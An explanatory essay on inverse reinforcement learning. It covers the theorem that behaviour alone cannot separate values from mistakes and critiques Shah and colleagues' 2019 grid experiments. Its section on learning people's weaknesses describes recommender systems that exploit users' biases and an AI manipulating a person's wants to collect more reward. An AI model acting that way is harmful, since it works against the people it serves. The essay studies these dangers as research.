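Researchers have responded to the problem of transfer by collecting broader data. Oh and Gobet list several models that use data from beyond laboratory experiments. Be.FM draws on the behavioural-science literature, Socrates on large social surveys, and HumanLLM, from 2026, on social media. Oh and Gobet expect that adding new kinds of experiment would help more than adding participants to old ones, since each doubling of the number of participants brought a smaller improvement.

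GeCCo, a different kind of successor built by Rmus and colleagues (2025), may be more useful for value learning. It uses a language model to write theories of behaviour as short computer programs. According to Oh and Gobet, these programs predicted people at least as well as both Centaur and the best hand-built models. If that result holds across more tasks, researchers may be able to get accurate predictions from a model with separate, readable parts for values and mistakes.

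### Predicting one particular person

Most of these comparisons average over many people, but an AI assistant usually has to predict one person. Binz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models predict people better when the transcripts include personal details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. The effect on predictions was negligible, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The models made little use of the participant's age even in studies of how behaviour changes with age.

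A person's past behaviour can be a better guide, but the large datasets contain only a narrow range of it. Oh and Gobet note that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same individual across experiments, so these datasets can't show, for example, whether someone who is impatient about money is also impatient about chores. The learned planners that Shah and colleagues proposed depend on people planning in much the same way across tasks, and more data of this kind would not test that assumption.

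Hand-built models have the advantage of needing little data about each person. A model that combines hand-built and learned parts could learn the general pattern from thousands of people and then adjust a few parameters, such as a discount rate, to the individual.

The better model therefore depends on the situation. A navigation system has records of huge numbers of trips, and tomorrow's trips will be much like yesterday's, so a learned model should predict them best. For a new kind of choice with only a few hundred observations, a good psychological theory is still valuable, especially as a starting point for training a neural network. Predicting whether someone will give up a career to care for a parent is much harder. They may face that decision only once, and it is very different from an experiment with slot machines and small bonuses. Centaur could produce a prediction where most hand-built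 models could not, but its laboratory scores are little help in judging how far to trust that prediction.

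## Whether behaviour alone can separate values from mistakes

Suppose a successor to Centaur could predict every choice a person would ever make. Paul Christiano considered this case in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), where a researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is the easy version of the problem, because nobody has to collect data or fit a model, but he thought it was still wide open.

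An AI system that followed the table would only copy the person. To do better than the person, it would have to know which entries were mistakes, which the table doesn't show. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" in IRL. The canteen example showed that researchers can't improve that model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions.

He made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. He did not expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought hand-built models would be difficult, because describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals was probably as hard as describing all of human behaviour. Cognitive science might even show that the question has no clear answer. If researchers asked what the human brain optimises,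 the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which is not what they were hoping to learn.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

To formalise this worry, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI system knows the person's policy perfectly, so further observation would teach it nothing. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, a compatible planner exists, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

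Older work on IRL had found milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which behaviour is best, and this ambiguity is harmless because the person's preferences stay in the same order. Behaviour in a single environment may also fit several different reward functions, but if the person acts optimally, researchers can narrow these down by observing the person in more environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe comes from not knowing how well the person plans, and it can remain even after researchers have observed the person in every environment.

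Some compatible pairs are absurd, and three of them matter for the rest of the argument. Suppose the canteen diner always takes cake at the counter and always chooses salad when ordering a week ahead. A sensible explanation might be that the diner values salad but gives in to cake when it is within reach. The degenerate pairs explain the same behaviour differently:

- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** The diner wants nothing, and the planner outputs these two choices whatever the reward function is.
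- **Greedy planner, reward for whatever was done.** The diner gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they did, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever was done.** The diner gets −1 for doing exactly what they did, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

| Choice | Sensible reward | Zero reward | Reward for whatever was done | Penalty for whatever was done |
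|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake at the counter | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Salad at the counter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake ordered ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salad ordered ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

All four pairs predict the diner's behaviour perfectly, but an AI system that tried to maximise the reward would act differently under each. With the sensible reward, it would choose salad in both situations. With zero reward, it would have no reason to prefer any option. With a reward for whatever the diner did, it would copy the diner, and with a penalty for whatever the diner did, it would do the opposite.

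### How much a wrong choice could cost

The usual measure of the damage is regret, which is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the actual policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for systems that see only a corrupted version of their reward. If any reward function could be the true one, then for every policy π that the AI system might follow,

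max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The left side is the largest regret that π could have under any reward function R. The right side is half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

A choice between cake and salad shows why. Suppose each dish is worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, from choosing a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If the system always orders cake, its regret is 0 when cake is worth 1 and salad −1, and 2 when those values are reversed. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in both cases. Whatever it does, the two regrets add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The same argument applies to longer tasks, because reversing a reward function turns the worst policy into the best one.

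So even a system that had observed the diner's whole life could not be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. This is a worst case, and a system's expected performance can be much better if it assigns higher probabilities to some reward functions than to others. But the theorem implies that it can't learn those probabilities from behaviour alone.

### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a law to data, since infinitely many laws fit any finite set of observations. They usually solve it by preferring simple laws, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not solve the problem for values.

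They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something. The argument has three steps:

1. A short program can turn any compatible pair into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, it only has to add an instruction to ignore the reward.
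3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

If the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and each conversion adds 50, the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100. A sensible pair could be clearly simpler than these only if it were close to the shortest possible explanation of the behaviour.

Simplicity is also a poor way to distinguish the sensible pair of planner and reward from its reversal. Suppose we reverse the reward for the diner who values salad, so that salad is worth −1, and change the planner so that it reverses the reward back before using it. The behaviour stays the same, and the program changes by about two minus signs. Under the new pair, the diner prefers cake, gets it at the counter and mistakenly orders salad when ordering ahead. This explanation doesn't sound absurd, since some people do plan more austere lives than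 they want. An AI system that accepted it would order cake every time.

### What the argument leaves open

The simplicity argument is not a complete proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann call parts of it semi-formal. One gap is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann require that operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign add at most a constant c to the length, and they call a language "reasonable" if c seems small enough. For any two languages, a pair's lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

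Another gap is that the claim that sensible pairs are much more complex than degenerate ones is only a conjecture. The evidence for it includes anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong the bias is for every product and every person. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information about mistakes, because in two of them the person never makes one and in the third the person gets everything wrong.

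This doesn't quite establish the conjecture. Human behaviour is also very complex, and the shortest program that produces it might contain separate parts for wants and planning, if that is how the behaviour arises. The sensible pair would then be the simplest one, and the degenerate pairs in the example above could be 100 bits longer. Under the usual rule, which halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, that would make them about 10³⁰ times less likely.

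A comparison with physics illustrates the objection. Physicists explain events by combining laws with a starting state. By the reasoning above, an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens would be nearly as simple as the best explanation. Yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

Defenders of the conjecture can answer that a sensible pair has to produce the behaviour and also determine how mistaken each action was, and that this second part would have to add almost no complexity. That seems doubtful, because people who agree about what someone did often disagree about whether it was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox,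 a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a problem. It differs from the sensible pair by a few symbols, and how much those symbols count depends on the programming language, so the difference is a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants salad or wants to avoid it.

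Changing the measure of complexity does not obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding the program's running time to its length, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses different degenerate pairs in two groups of situations could still meet that requirement.

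### Watching people in more environments

Observing people in more environments helps separate values from mistakes only if the researcher also assumes something about how people choose, because a planner that ignores the reward function can output any policy, however many situations the policy covers.

Economists reached a related conclusion about models in which people make a series of decisions over time. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour in these models depends on the person's rewards, how much they care about the future, and what they believe their actions will lead to. The data can't determine all three without further restrictions, because the models assume a Boltzmann-type choice rule, under which choices reveal only differences in value between actions.

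Researchers therefore add restrictions. One is to assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This is a normative assumption because it excludes mistakes due to false beliefs, and a system using it would misread the woman who overestimates the danger of an icy bridge. Another restriction is to treat the reward as known. If a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, researchers can work out what the player believes, provided they also restrict the form those beliefs can take.

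*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses such an assumption to infer people's utilities from their behaviour in several environments with different rewards. It assumes that people maximise utility but that paying attention takes effort, much as in resource rationality. A person's actions across these environments must satisfy a set of linear inequalities to be consistent with this account. Solving the inequalities gives a range of possible utilities instead of a single answer. The assumption is refuted if a person's choices violate the inequalities, but even choices that satisfy them could come from mistakes of another kind.

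*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) weakens the assumption that people are already competent by studying someone who is still learning to act well while an AI system watches. It assumes either that the person has "no regret", meaning roughly that their average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that their behaviour settles into a Boltzmann policy. In these settings, the paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences and shows that no guarantee is possible for others.

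This lets a system treat a beginner's early errors as errors, which a model that assumes constant noise does poorly. The normative assumption is that practice removes people's mistakes. That is reasonable for someone learning a card game, but much less reasonable for Bob, the long-term smoker who would refuse an effective treatment. His behaviour settled long ago, so the assumption implies that he wants to smoke.

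### Asking people about their mistakes

If the diner tells the system that taking the cake was a mistake, that statement is also behaviour the system has to interpret. A planner that ignores the reward function can produce both the choice of cake and the sentence "I wish I had taken the salad".

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that an AI system could read every psychology paper ever written and treat each as one more human action, which it might have predicted. It compares this to listening to a dishonest politician, where a listener learns something from the speech, but not by taking it literally. To learn about mistakes from the papers, the system has to assume that they mostly describe people truthfully. That assumption is normative, although it is mild and hardly anyone would dispute it.

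It is an open question how much a few mild assumptions would help. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, researchers label some examples, such as a case of anchoring labelled as a bias. The system forms a rough idea of bias from these examples and can then learn much more from books, encyclopaedias and psychology papers. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and the moral preference for purity draws on the emotion of disgust. The system would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors elsewhere, and making it more intelligent would not help.

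A commenter on that essay, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, so the system could flag a possible bias where the two differ, as when the diner takes cake but approves of salad. This method needs fewer labels, but it assumes that someone has the same preferences when acting and when approving. It also can't detect a bias that affects both equally.

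People's judgements of themselves are unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed people's answers about their own values, and evidence that people partly overlook their own biases. If the diner approves of salad when asked in the morning and cake when asked at noon, someone still has to decide which answer reflects the diner's values.

People interpret each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn purely from observation. For example, most people take shouting and a red face as signs of anger and treat anger as unpleasant. An AI system would need some version of these assumptions, even though they seem too obvious to mention.

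### Looking at how people reason

Two people can do the same thing for different reasons, so a system might learn more by examining how each person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

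Perhaps Alice wants the money and has calculated from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could see the difference in the code. One version would estimate her chances from the cards and call if she was likely to win, while the other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if she was likely to lose.

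The code settles the question only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and human brains don't have named variables. The sequel to Armstrong's essay, whose main title is also *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes knowing a mechanism from knowing what its parts mean. In a diagram of an agent, someone could swap the labels on the "beliefs" and "preferences" boxes without changing the wiring. Someone could also shrink both boxes until they only pass information along and call everything else the "action selector", which would recreate the indifferent planner inside the agent.

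To exclude such labellings, researchers have to add assumptions about preferences, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs. According to the essay, simplicity works well for choosing between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, but not for choosing labels.

Even fully understanding an agent's mechanism can leave open what the agent values. In an informal account of the theorem, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until somebody flips a switch, then press a different button until the switch is flipped back. One could interpret the switch as overriding the agent's wish to press the original button, like coercive brain surgery. It could also be freeing the agent from annoying social obligations that kept it from the button it always wanted, or just changing what the agent enjoys.

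Humans provide more information than this agent does, including feelings of pleasure and disgust. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* treats such feelings as evidence about values that a person can weigh against other explanations. Someone disgusted by a dish of insects may know that any insect in their mouth disgusts them, and so give the feeling less weight as a sign of what they value. This seems a sensible way to interpret feelings, but it relies on the normative assumption that felt reward is evidence of value, and on further judgements about when to discount it.

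### How practical systems choose an explanation

No AI system searches through all possible programs for the shortest one. Neural networks favour some solutions because of their architecture, starting point and training method, and developers often add regularisation, which penalises complexity. In a note introducing Armstrong's account, Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to these techniques, although he finds the proof suggestive.

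This does limit the simplicity argument, but it doesn't affect the basic theorem. A network that learns a planner and a reward function together will still arrive at one compatible pair out of many. If features of its design make it avoid the degenerate pairs, those features function as a normative assumption, even if nobody chose them for that reason. Researchers would then have to find out whether the same features also lead it to the right pair, which they can't do by measuring how accurately it predicts behaviour.

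Stating the assumptions openly is safer. Shah and colleagues did this by assuming either that some rewards were known or that people were close to optimal. Commenters on Armstrong's account proposed similar rules, including that a planner should do much better than chance at earning its reward.

In the diner example, the competence rule excludes the zero reward, which nobody can earn, and the anti-greedy planner, which always fails. But it also excludes the sensible explanation, in which the diner succeeds when ordering ahead and fails at the counter, and so does no better than chance. The only reward that passes is the one for whatever the diner did, and an AI system that adopted it would copy the diner. If the diner ordered ahead on four days out of five, the sensible explanation would pass too and its reverse would fail. The rule therefore works best when people get what they want most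 of the time.

A reply in the same discussion raised the harder case that people may be making the future worse than random actions would, through effects they don't yet understand. A system that assumed people are better than chance at getting what they want would then infer that they prefer the worse future. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious rules exclude many reward functions, but he doubted that they would leave only safe ones. He thought that adding enough examples to exclude the unsafe ones would amount to specifying the right reward function by hand.

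### Learning people's weaknesses

A system that can tell what people want from the mistakes they make can use its knowledge of the mistakes against them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that an AI system that knows only what people want has to offer them something they value to get what it is after, while one that knows only their biases can get it by exploiting those biases.

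They illustrated this with a simulated service that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes a video is

exp(−d₁² − d₂²)

where d₁ measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and d₂ how far it is from their weaknesses. Only the first distance affects how much the user benefits, which is 10 − 100 · d₁². Zero stands for whatever the user would have done instead.

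For example, a video with d₁² = 0.05 and d₂² = 0.8 gives the user a benefit of 5, but they will finish it only 43% of the time. A video with d₁² = 0.2 and d₂² = 0.05 leaves the user worse off by 10, but they will finish it 78% of the time. A system that maximises completed videos would recommend the second video.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A system that knew both the users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off by 2.4 a day. With a system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy, they finished about 46% and gained a benefit of about 3. Among the systems that maximised viewing with incomplete knowledge, the one that started with only the user's preferences did the least harm, while the one that started with only their weaknesses did the most harm early on.

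These differences faded because each system learned the rest from what users watched. In the long run, a system's goal mattered more than the information it started with. The simulation assumes that satisfying preferences benefits people and exploiting weaknesses does not, so it illustrates the danger more than it tests it. But Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment with a similar pattern, in which people clicked more because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would have made the service worse.

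They conclude that an AI system should learn preferences directly rather than deducing them from biases it learned first. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, adds that the preferences should be labelled as such. This counts against methods that infer preferences and biases together, as Evans and colleagues did with their restaurant walks. But supplying the labels requires normative assumptions. Some kinds of help also require knowledge of biases, since a system can hardly protect the diner from temptation without some idea of what tempts them.

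A system that tries to satisfy people's preferences could also be dangerous if it can change them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that is slightly unsure whether a person's altered wants would be genuine. Suppose someone's present wants are hard to satisfy and will earn them 40 units of reward. The system could manipulate the person into wanting something easy, which would be worth 1,000 units if the new want is genuine and 30 by the old standard if it isn't. Even at a 5% chance that the new want is genuine, the expected reward from manipulation is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 30 = 78.5, nearly twice the 40 from leaving the person alone.

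## What happened when an AI system had to learn people's biases

A system cannot separate people's values from their mistakes using behaviour alone, but with one or two extra assumptions it might do so well enough in practice. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested this by giving a neural network thousands of examples of simulated people crossing grids. They did not program in any of those people's biases, and they measured how well the network could work out what the people wanted. It did better when it learned how the people planned than when it relied on a fixed assumption about their planning, but much of the improvement came from detecting random errors rather than systematic ones.

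### What the system could assume

The experiment relies on the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone cannot rule out the reversed explanation, in which people hate the squares they head for and always plan as badly as possible, because they would still be planning in the same way each time.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried two ways of adding information:

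- Known rewards: the system has the person's true rewards for some tasks. It can compare what the person wanted with what they did, learn how they plan, and apply this to tasks where it does not know the rewards.
- Near-optimality: the system has no true rewards but assumes that the person plans almost perfectly.

Both are normative assumptions. Known rewards let the system identify which moves were mistakes in the training tasks, and assuming near-optimality rules out the reversed explanation. The network still has to learn what kind of mistakes the person makes, because neither assumption specifies this.

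People also change how they plan as they gain experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that several earlier methods for learning people's errors, including those of Reddy and colleagues and of Laidlaw and Dragan, treat a person's policy as fixed. A planner that stays the same across thousands of tasks has a similar limitation.

### A network built to plan

Shah and colleagues needed a network that could turn a grid and its rewards into a policy, as a planner does. They used a value iteration network, a design from *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) that imitates a standard method for finding the best route.

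Value iteration gives every square a value and improves these values over many passes. On each pass, a square becomes more valuable if a good square is within reach, so the influence of a reward spreads outwards by about one square at a time. Suppose that a move to the right succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise slips up or down. Ignoring any discount for delay, its value is

Q(right) = r + 0.8 · V(right) + 0.1 · V(above) + 0.1 · V(below)

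Here r is the reward for the current square, and each V is the value of a neighbouring square from the previous pass. The method repeats this calculation for every other move, and the highest result becomes the square's new value.

Image-recognition networks already perform both these operations, the first by convolution and the second by max pooling, which keeps the largest of several results. A network that repeats the two steps ten times carries out ten passes of value iteration. The network can learn the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from examples, so nobody has to supply them.

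Those weights can also represent a bias. Suppose the current square has no reward, the square to the right is worth 10, the one above is worth −50 and the one below is worth 0. Moving right is worth 8 − 5 = 3, so a good planner prefers a safe detour worth 5. An overconfident planner might instead use weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, value the move at 9.6 − 1 = 8.6 and take the risk. If a network has learned these weights, overconfidence can explain why someone walks past a penalty, and the system doesn't have to infer that they don't mind it.

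With ten passes on a grid 14 squares wide, a distant reward may have no effect on the planner. Shah told Filan that his network probably looked too few steps ahead to reproduce optimal planning exactly. He also said that it learned poorly at first. He then worked out by hand which weights would produce optimal routes and found that the network could not represent them. It did much better once he added an extra layer for processing rewards. So even this test of learning from data used a network with a good deal of planning built in, and Shah had to understand planning to make it work.

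### Learning the planner and the rewards

Training brings the network's policy closer to the person's by adjusting either the network's weights or the rewards it receives. Adjusting the weights while the rewards stay fixed teaches the network how the person plans. IRL instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards.

The known-reward method, called Algorithm 1 in the paper, has two steps:

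1. Take the tasks with known rewards and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the person's policies.
2. Fix the weights. For each remaining task, adjust the rewards until the network's policy matches the person's.

The near-optimal method, Algorithm 2, has to learn the planner without any known rewards:

1. Generate 7,000 grids with random rewards and compute the optimal policy for each.
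2. Train the network to reproduce these policies, so that it starts as a nearly optimal planner.
3. Fix the weights and make a first estimate of what the person wanted in each of their tasks.
4. Adjust the weights and the rewards together until the network's policies match the person's.

In the last step, only the starting point keeps the planner close to optimal. Filan objected that the strength of the assumption then depends on details such as how long training runs and how large each adjustment is. He suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal planner's weights. Shah agreed that this seemed better and would be easier to control. He had used the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of and worked reasonably well.

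### The experiment

Each grid had 14 by 14 squares, with walls on at most half of them and rewards or penalties on seven. Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of people: an optimal planner, the naive and sophisticated agents who face temptation, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. Each kind came in two versions. The noise-free version always chose what it considered the best move, and the noisy version chose by the Boltzmann rule.

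For each of these twelve simulated people, the system received 8,000 policies. The known-reward method also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks and had to infer them for the other 1,000. The near-optimal method received no true rewards.

This is far more information than anyone has about a real person. A policy gives the person's choice on every open square, and each grid had at least 98 open squares, so the known-reward method learned from at least 686,000 decisions by one individual whose goals it was given. Psych-101, the large collection of psychology experiments used to train Centaur, has about 178 choices per participant. Shah and colleagues say the methods could also learn from ordinary routes, but their results come from full policies.

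The researchers scored an inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah explained to Filan that this score depends mostly on finding the most valuable square. Suppose the three best squares are worth 10, 8 and 3 for each step spent there. A system that correctly values the best square at 10 but values the others at 0 will go to the best square and score close to 100%. One that gets the 8 and the 3 right but values the best square at 7 will go to the second-best square and score about 80%. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that the system has learned the rest of what the person wants.

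One rival method assumed that everyone was optimal, and the other assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational. Shah and colleagues gave both the same kind of network, trained on simulated data from the assumed type of person. This isolates the effect of learning the planner, but it puts the rival methods at a disadvantage. Shah told Filan that a researcher who assumed Boltzmann rationality would not need an approximate network and would do better without one.

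### Random errors and systematic biases

The table gives the average share of the maximum reward. The last two columns are averages over the noise-free and noisy people, calculated from the paper's results for each simulated person.

| Method | All twelve | Noise-free | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimality | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
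| Boltzmann rationality assumed | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Optimal planning assumed | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

On average, both methods that learned the planner did better than both that assumed one. This supports the proposal to learn biases from data, but the results differed between noise-free and noisy people. For noise-free people, assuming optimal planning did as well as learning from known rewards, even though five of the six people had a bias. The optimal assumption did worse with noisy people, because a planner that does not allow for accidents has to treat an accidental step away from a prize as something the person wanted.

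A researcher who knew only whether a person's choices were noisy could assume Boltzmann rationality if they were and optimal planning if they were not. With the same networks, this approach would have averaged 85.7%. The near-optimal method scored 86.4%, only 0.7 percentage points higher.

The known-reward method did learn something about systematic bias. Nearly all of its remaining advantage came from two of the twelve people, the noisy versions of the agents who face temptation:

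| Method | Noisy naive agent | Noisy sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimality | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| Boltzmann rationality assumed | 77.3% | 74.5% |

For these agents, learning biases worked much better when some of the rewards were known. Without them, it did about as well as assuming Boltzmann rationality. The result is encouraging for researchers who can obtain true rewards, but it gives little support to the idea that a network can discover biases by itself from a rough assumption of competence.

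For the noise-free overconfident person, however, the known-reward method scored lower than the network that assumed optimal planning (82.1% compared with 87.5%). Shah had considered overconfidence one of the easiest biases for his network to represent, though he was not sure it could do so exactly. The bias may have mattered little here, because an overconfident person still heads for the best square, but by a riskier route.

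The known-reward method did better with noisy people than with noise-free ones, probably because a noise-free policy shows only which move is best on each square. A noisy policy also shows by how much, since moves with closer values have closer probabilities. Real observations would seldom reveal those probabilities so precisely.

Shah had expected known rewards to help more than they did. In six of the twelve cases, the near-optimal method scored higher than the known-reward method despite having less information. Shah and colleagues think this is because the near-optimal method began with a network that could already plan well, whereas the known-reward method had to learn planning from scratch. Most of the people they simulated were also near-optimal, as that method assumes, and none behaved like Bob, the smoker, who may for decades get the opposite of what he wants.

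### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network as the planner "dwarfed" the gain from learning biases. They based this on a comparison with an exact optimal planner, which they smoothed slightly so that they could work backwards through it to the rewards. When the person planned optimally and without noise, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-reward method and 86.2% for the near-optimal method.

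The last figure appears to be a mistake. In the paper's table, 86.2% belongs to a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. Adjusting them together, as the method is supposed to do, gave 88.5%. The loss from approximation was therefore about 10 or 11 points for this one person. Over all twelve people, the known-reward method gained 9.8 points over assuming Boltzmann behaviour and 22.5 over assuming optimal behaviour, so the loss is serious but not far larger than the gain.

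The choice of person also favoured the exact planner, because its assumption of optimal planning was correct for that person. Over all twelve people, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, well below both learned planners. It averaged 95.8% for the noise-free people and 48.1% for the noisy ones, and for two of the noisy people it recovered just 8.7%.

The paper's conclusion holds for the noise-free people. An exact planner that ignored bias scored higher than a network that tried to learn it, though the score mainly rewards finding the best square. The exact planner usually failed on the noisy people, and the network that assumed optimal planning failed on the same ones. This suggests that the assumption caused these failures, since the two planners had little else in common.

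The most useful comparison would be with an exact planner that allows for random errors, as used in ordinary Boltzmann IRL. The published results include only a neural network approximation of that planner. An exact version might have scored well above 79.7%, and perhaps above the 89.5% of the known-reward method. The experiment therefore shows that learning a planner beats assuming one when both use the same imperfect network, but it doesn't show whether learning would beat the existing method, ordinary Boltzmann IRL.

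### The best predictions came with the worst rewards

In one variant, Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal start. The planner and the rewards began untrained and adjusted to each other, with only the shared planner to constrain them. They also measured how well each method predicted the person's moves on new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the results for the noise-free optimal person:

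| Method | Reward recovered | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned together, starting near optimality | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Optimal planning assumed | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Boltzmann rationality assumed | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that recovered almost no reward made the best predictions, and it did so for all twelve people. The exact planner recovered the most reward and predicted worst, only slightly better than guessing among the five possible moves. (High accuracy is difficult for every method here, because several moves are often equally good.)

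The system could predict well and still infer useless rewards because nothing forced its "rewards" to represent what the person wanted. During training they are only numbers fed to the planner, so any encoding works if the planner produces the right moves from it. High numbers could mark squares to avoid, for instance, as long as the planner treats them that way. An ordinary planner given the same numbers as rewards would then go to the wrong squares. Shah told Filan that rewards and penalties in these grids roughly balanced, so planning with a random reward function should earn about zero, which is close to what happened.

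Strangely, the paper reports the same score for all twelve people, 2.6% with a margin of 3.7 points. Either the table contains a mistake or the inferred rewards led to the same behaviour whichever person the system had observed. The main result doesn't depend on these identical scores, because the related variant that alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards also failed without the near-optimal start, averaging −3.9%.

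This is the experimental counterpart of the proof that any reward function can fit any behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans had worried that selecting models by their predictions could favour the wrong values. In this experiment, anyone who chose among the six methods by testing their predictions on new grids would have picked the one whose rewards were nearly worthless. Researchers normally rely on such tests to find out whether a model has learned something real.

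However, among the four network methods that had some assumption about the person or some known rewards, those that predicted behaviour more accurately also tended to recover more reward in this case. Predictive accuracy may be a reasonable guide once an assumption has ruled out the degenerate explanations, but it cannot replace the assumption.

### A later test with a stronger network

Value iteration networks were a weak point in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve as better planners became available. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that the networks often got stuck where every neighbouring square looked worse. Their design also harmed performance by treating every move as possible from every square.

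Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoided these problems by leaving out the planner. They repeated the grid experiment with a U-Net, a type of network developed for images that produces a number for every position in a picture. The network used the person's policy and the position of the walls to estimate the reward for each square. They trained it on 5,000 policies with their true rewards and used 2,000 more to check its progress.

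The U-Net came close to the maximum score for every kind of simulated person. Schwarzer and colleagues also reran the 2019 methods, using the original code where possible, and the U-Net matched or beat the known-reward method in every case. They suspect that it did better because it didn't have to learn a planner and then work backwards through it. If so, much of the loss in 2019 came from those two steps, and learning from data is more promising than it appeared from the original scores.

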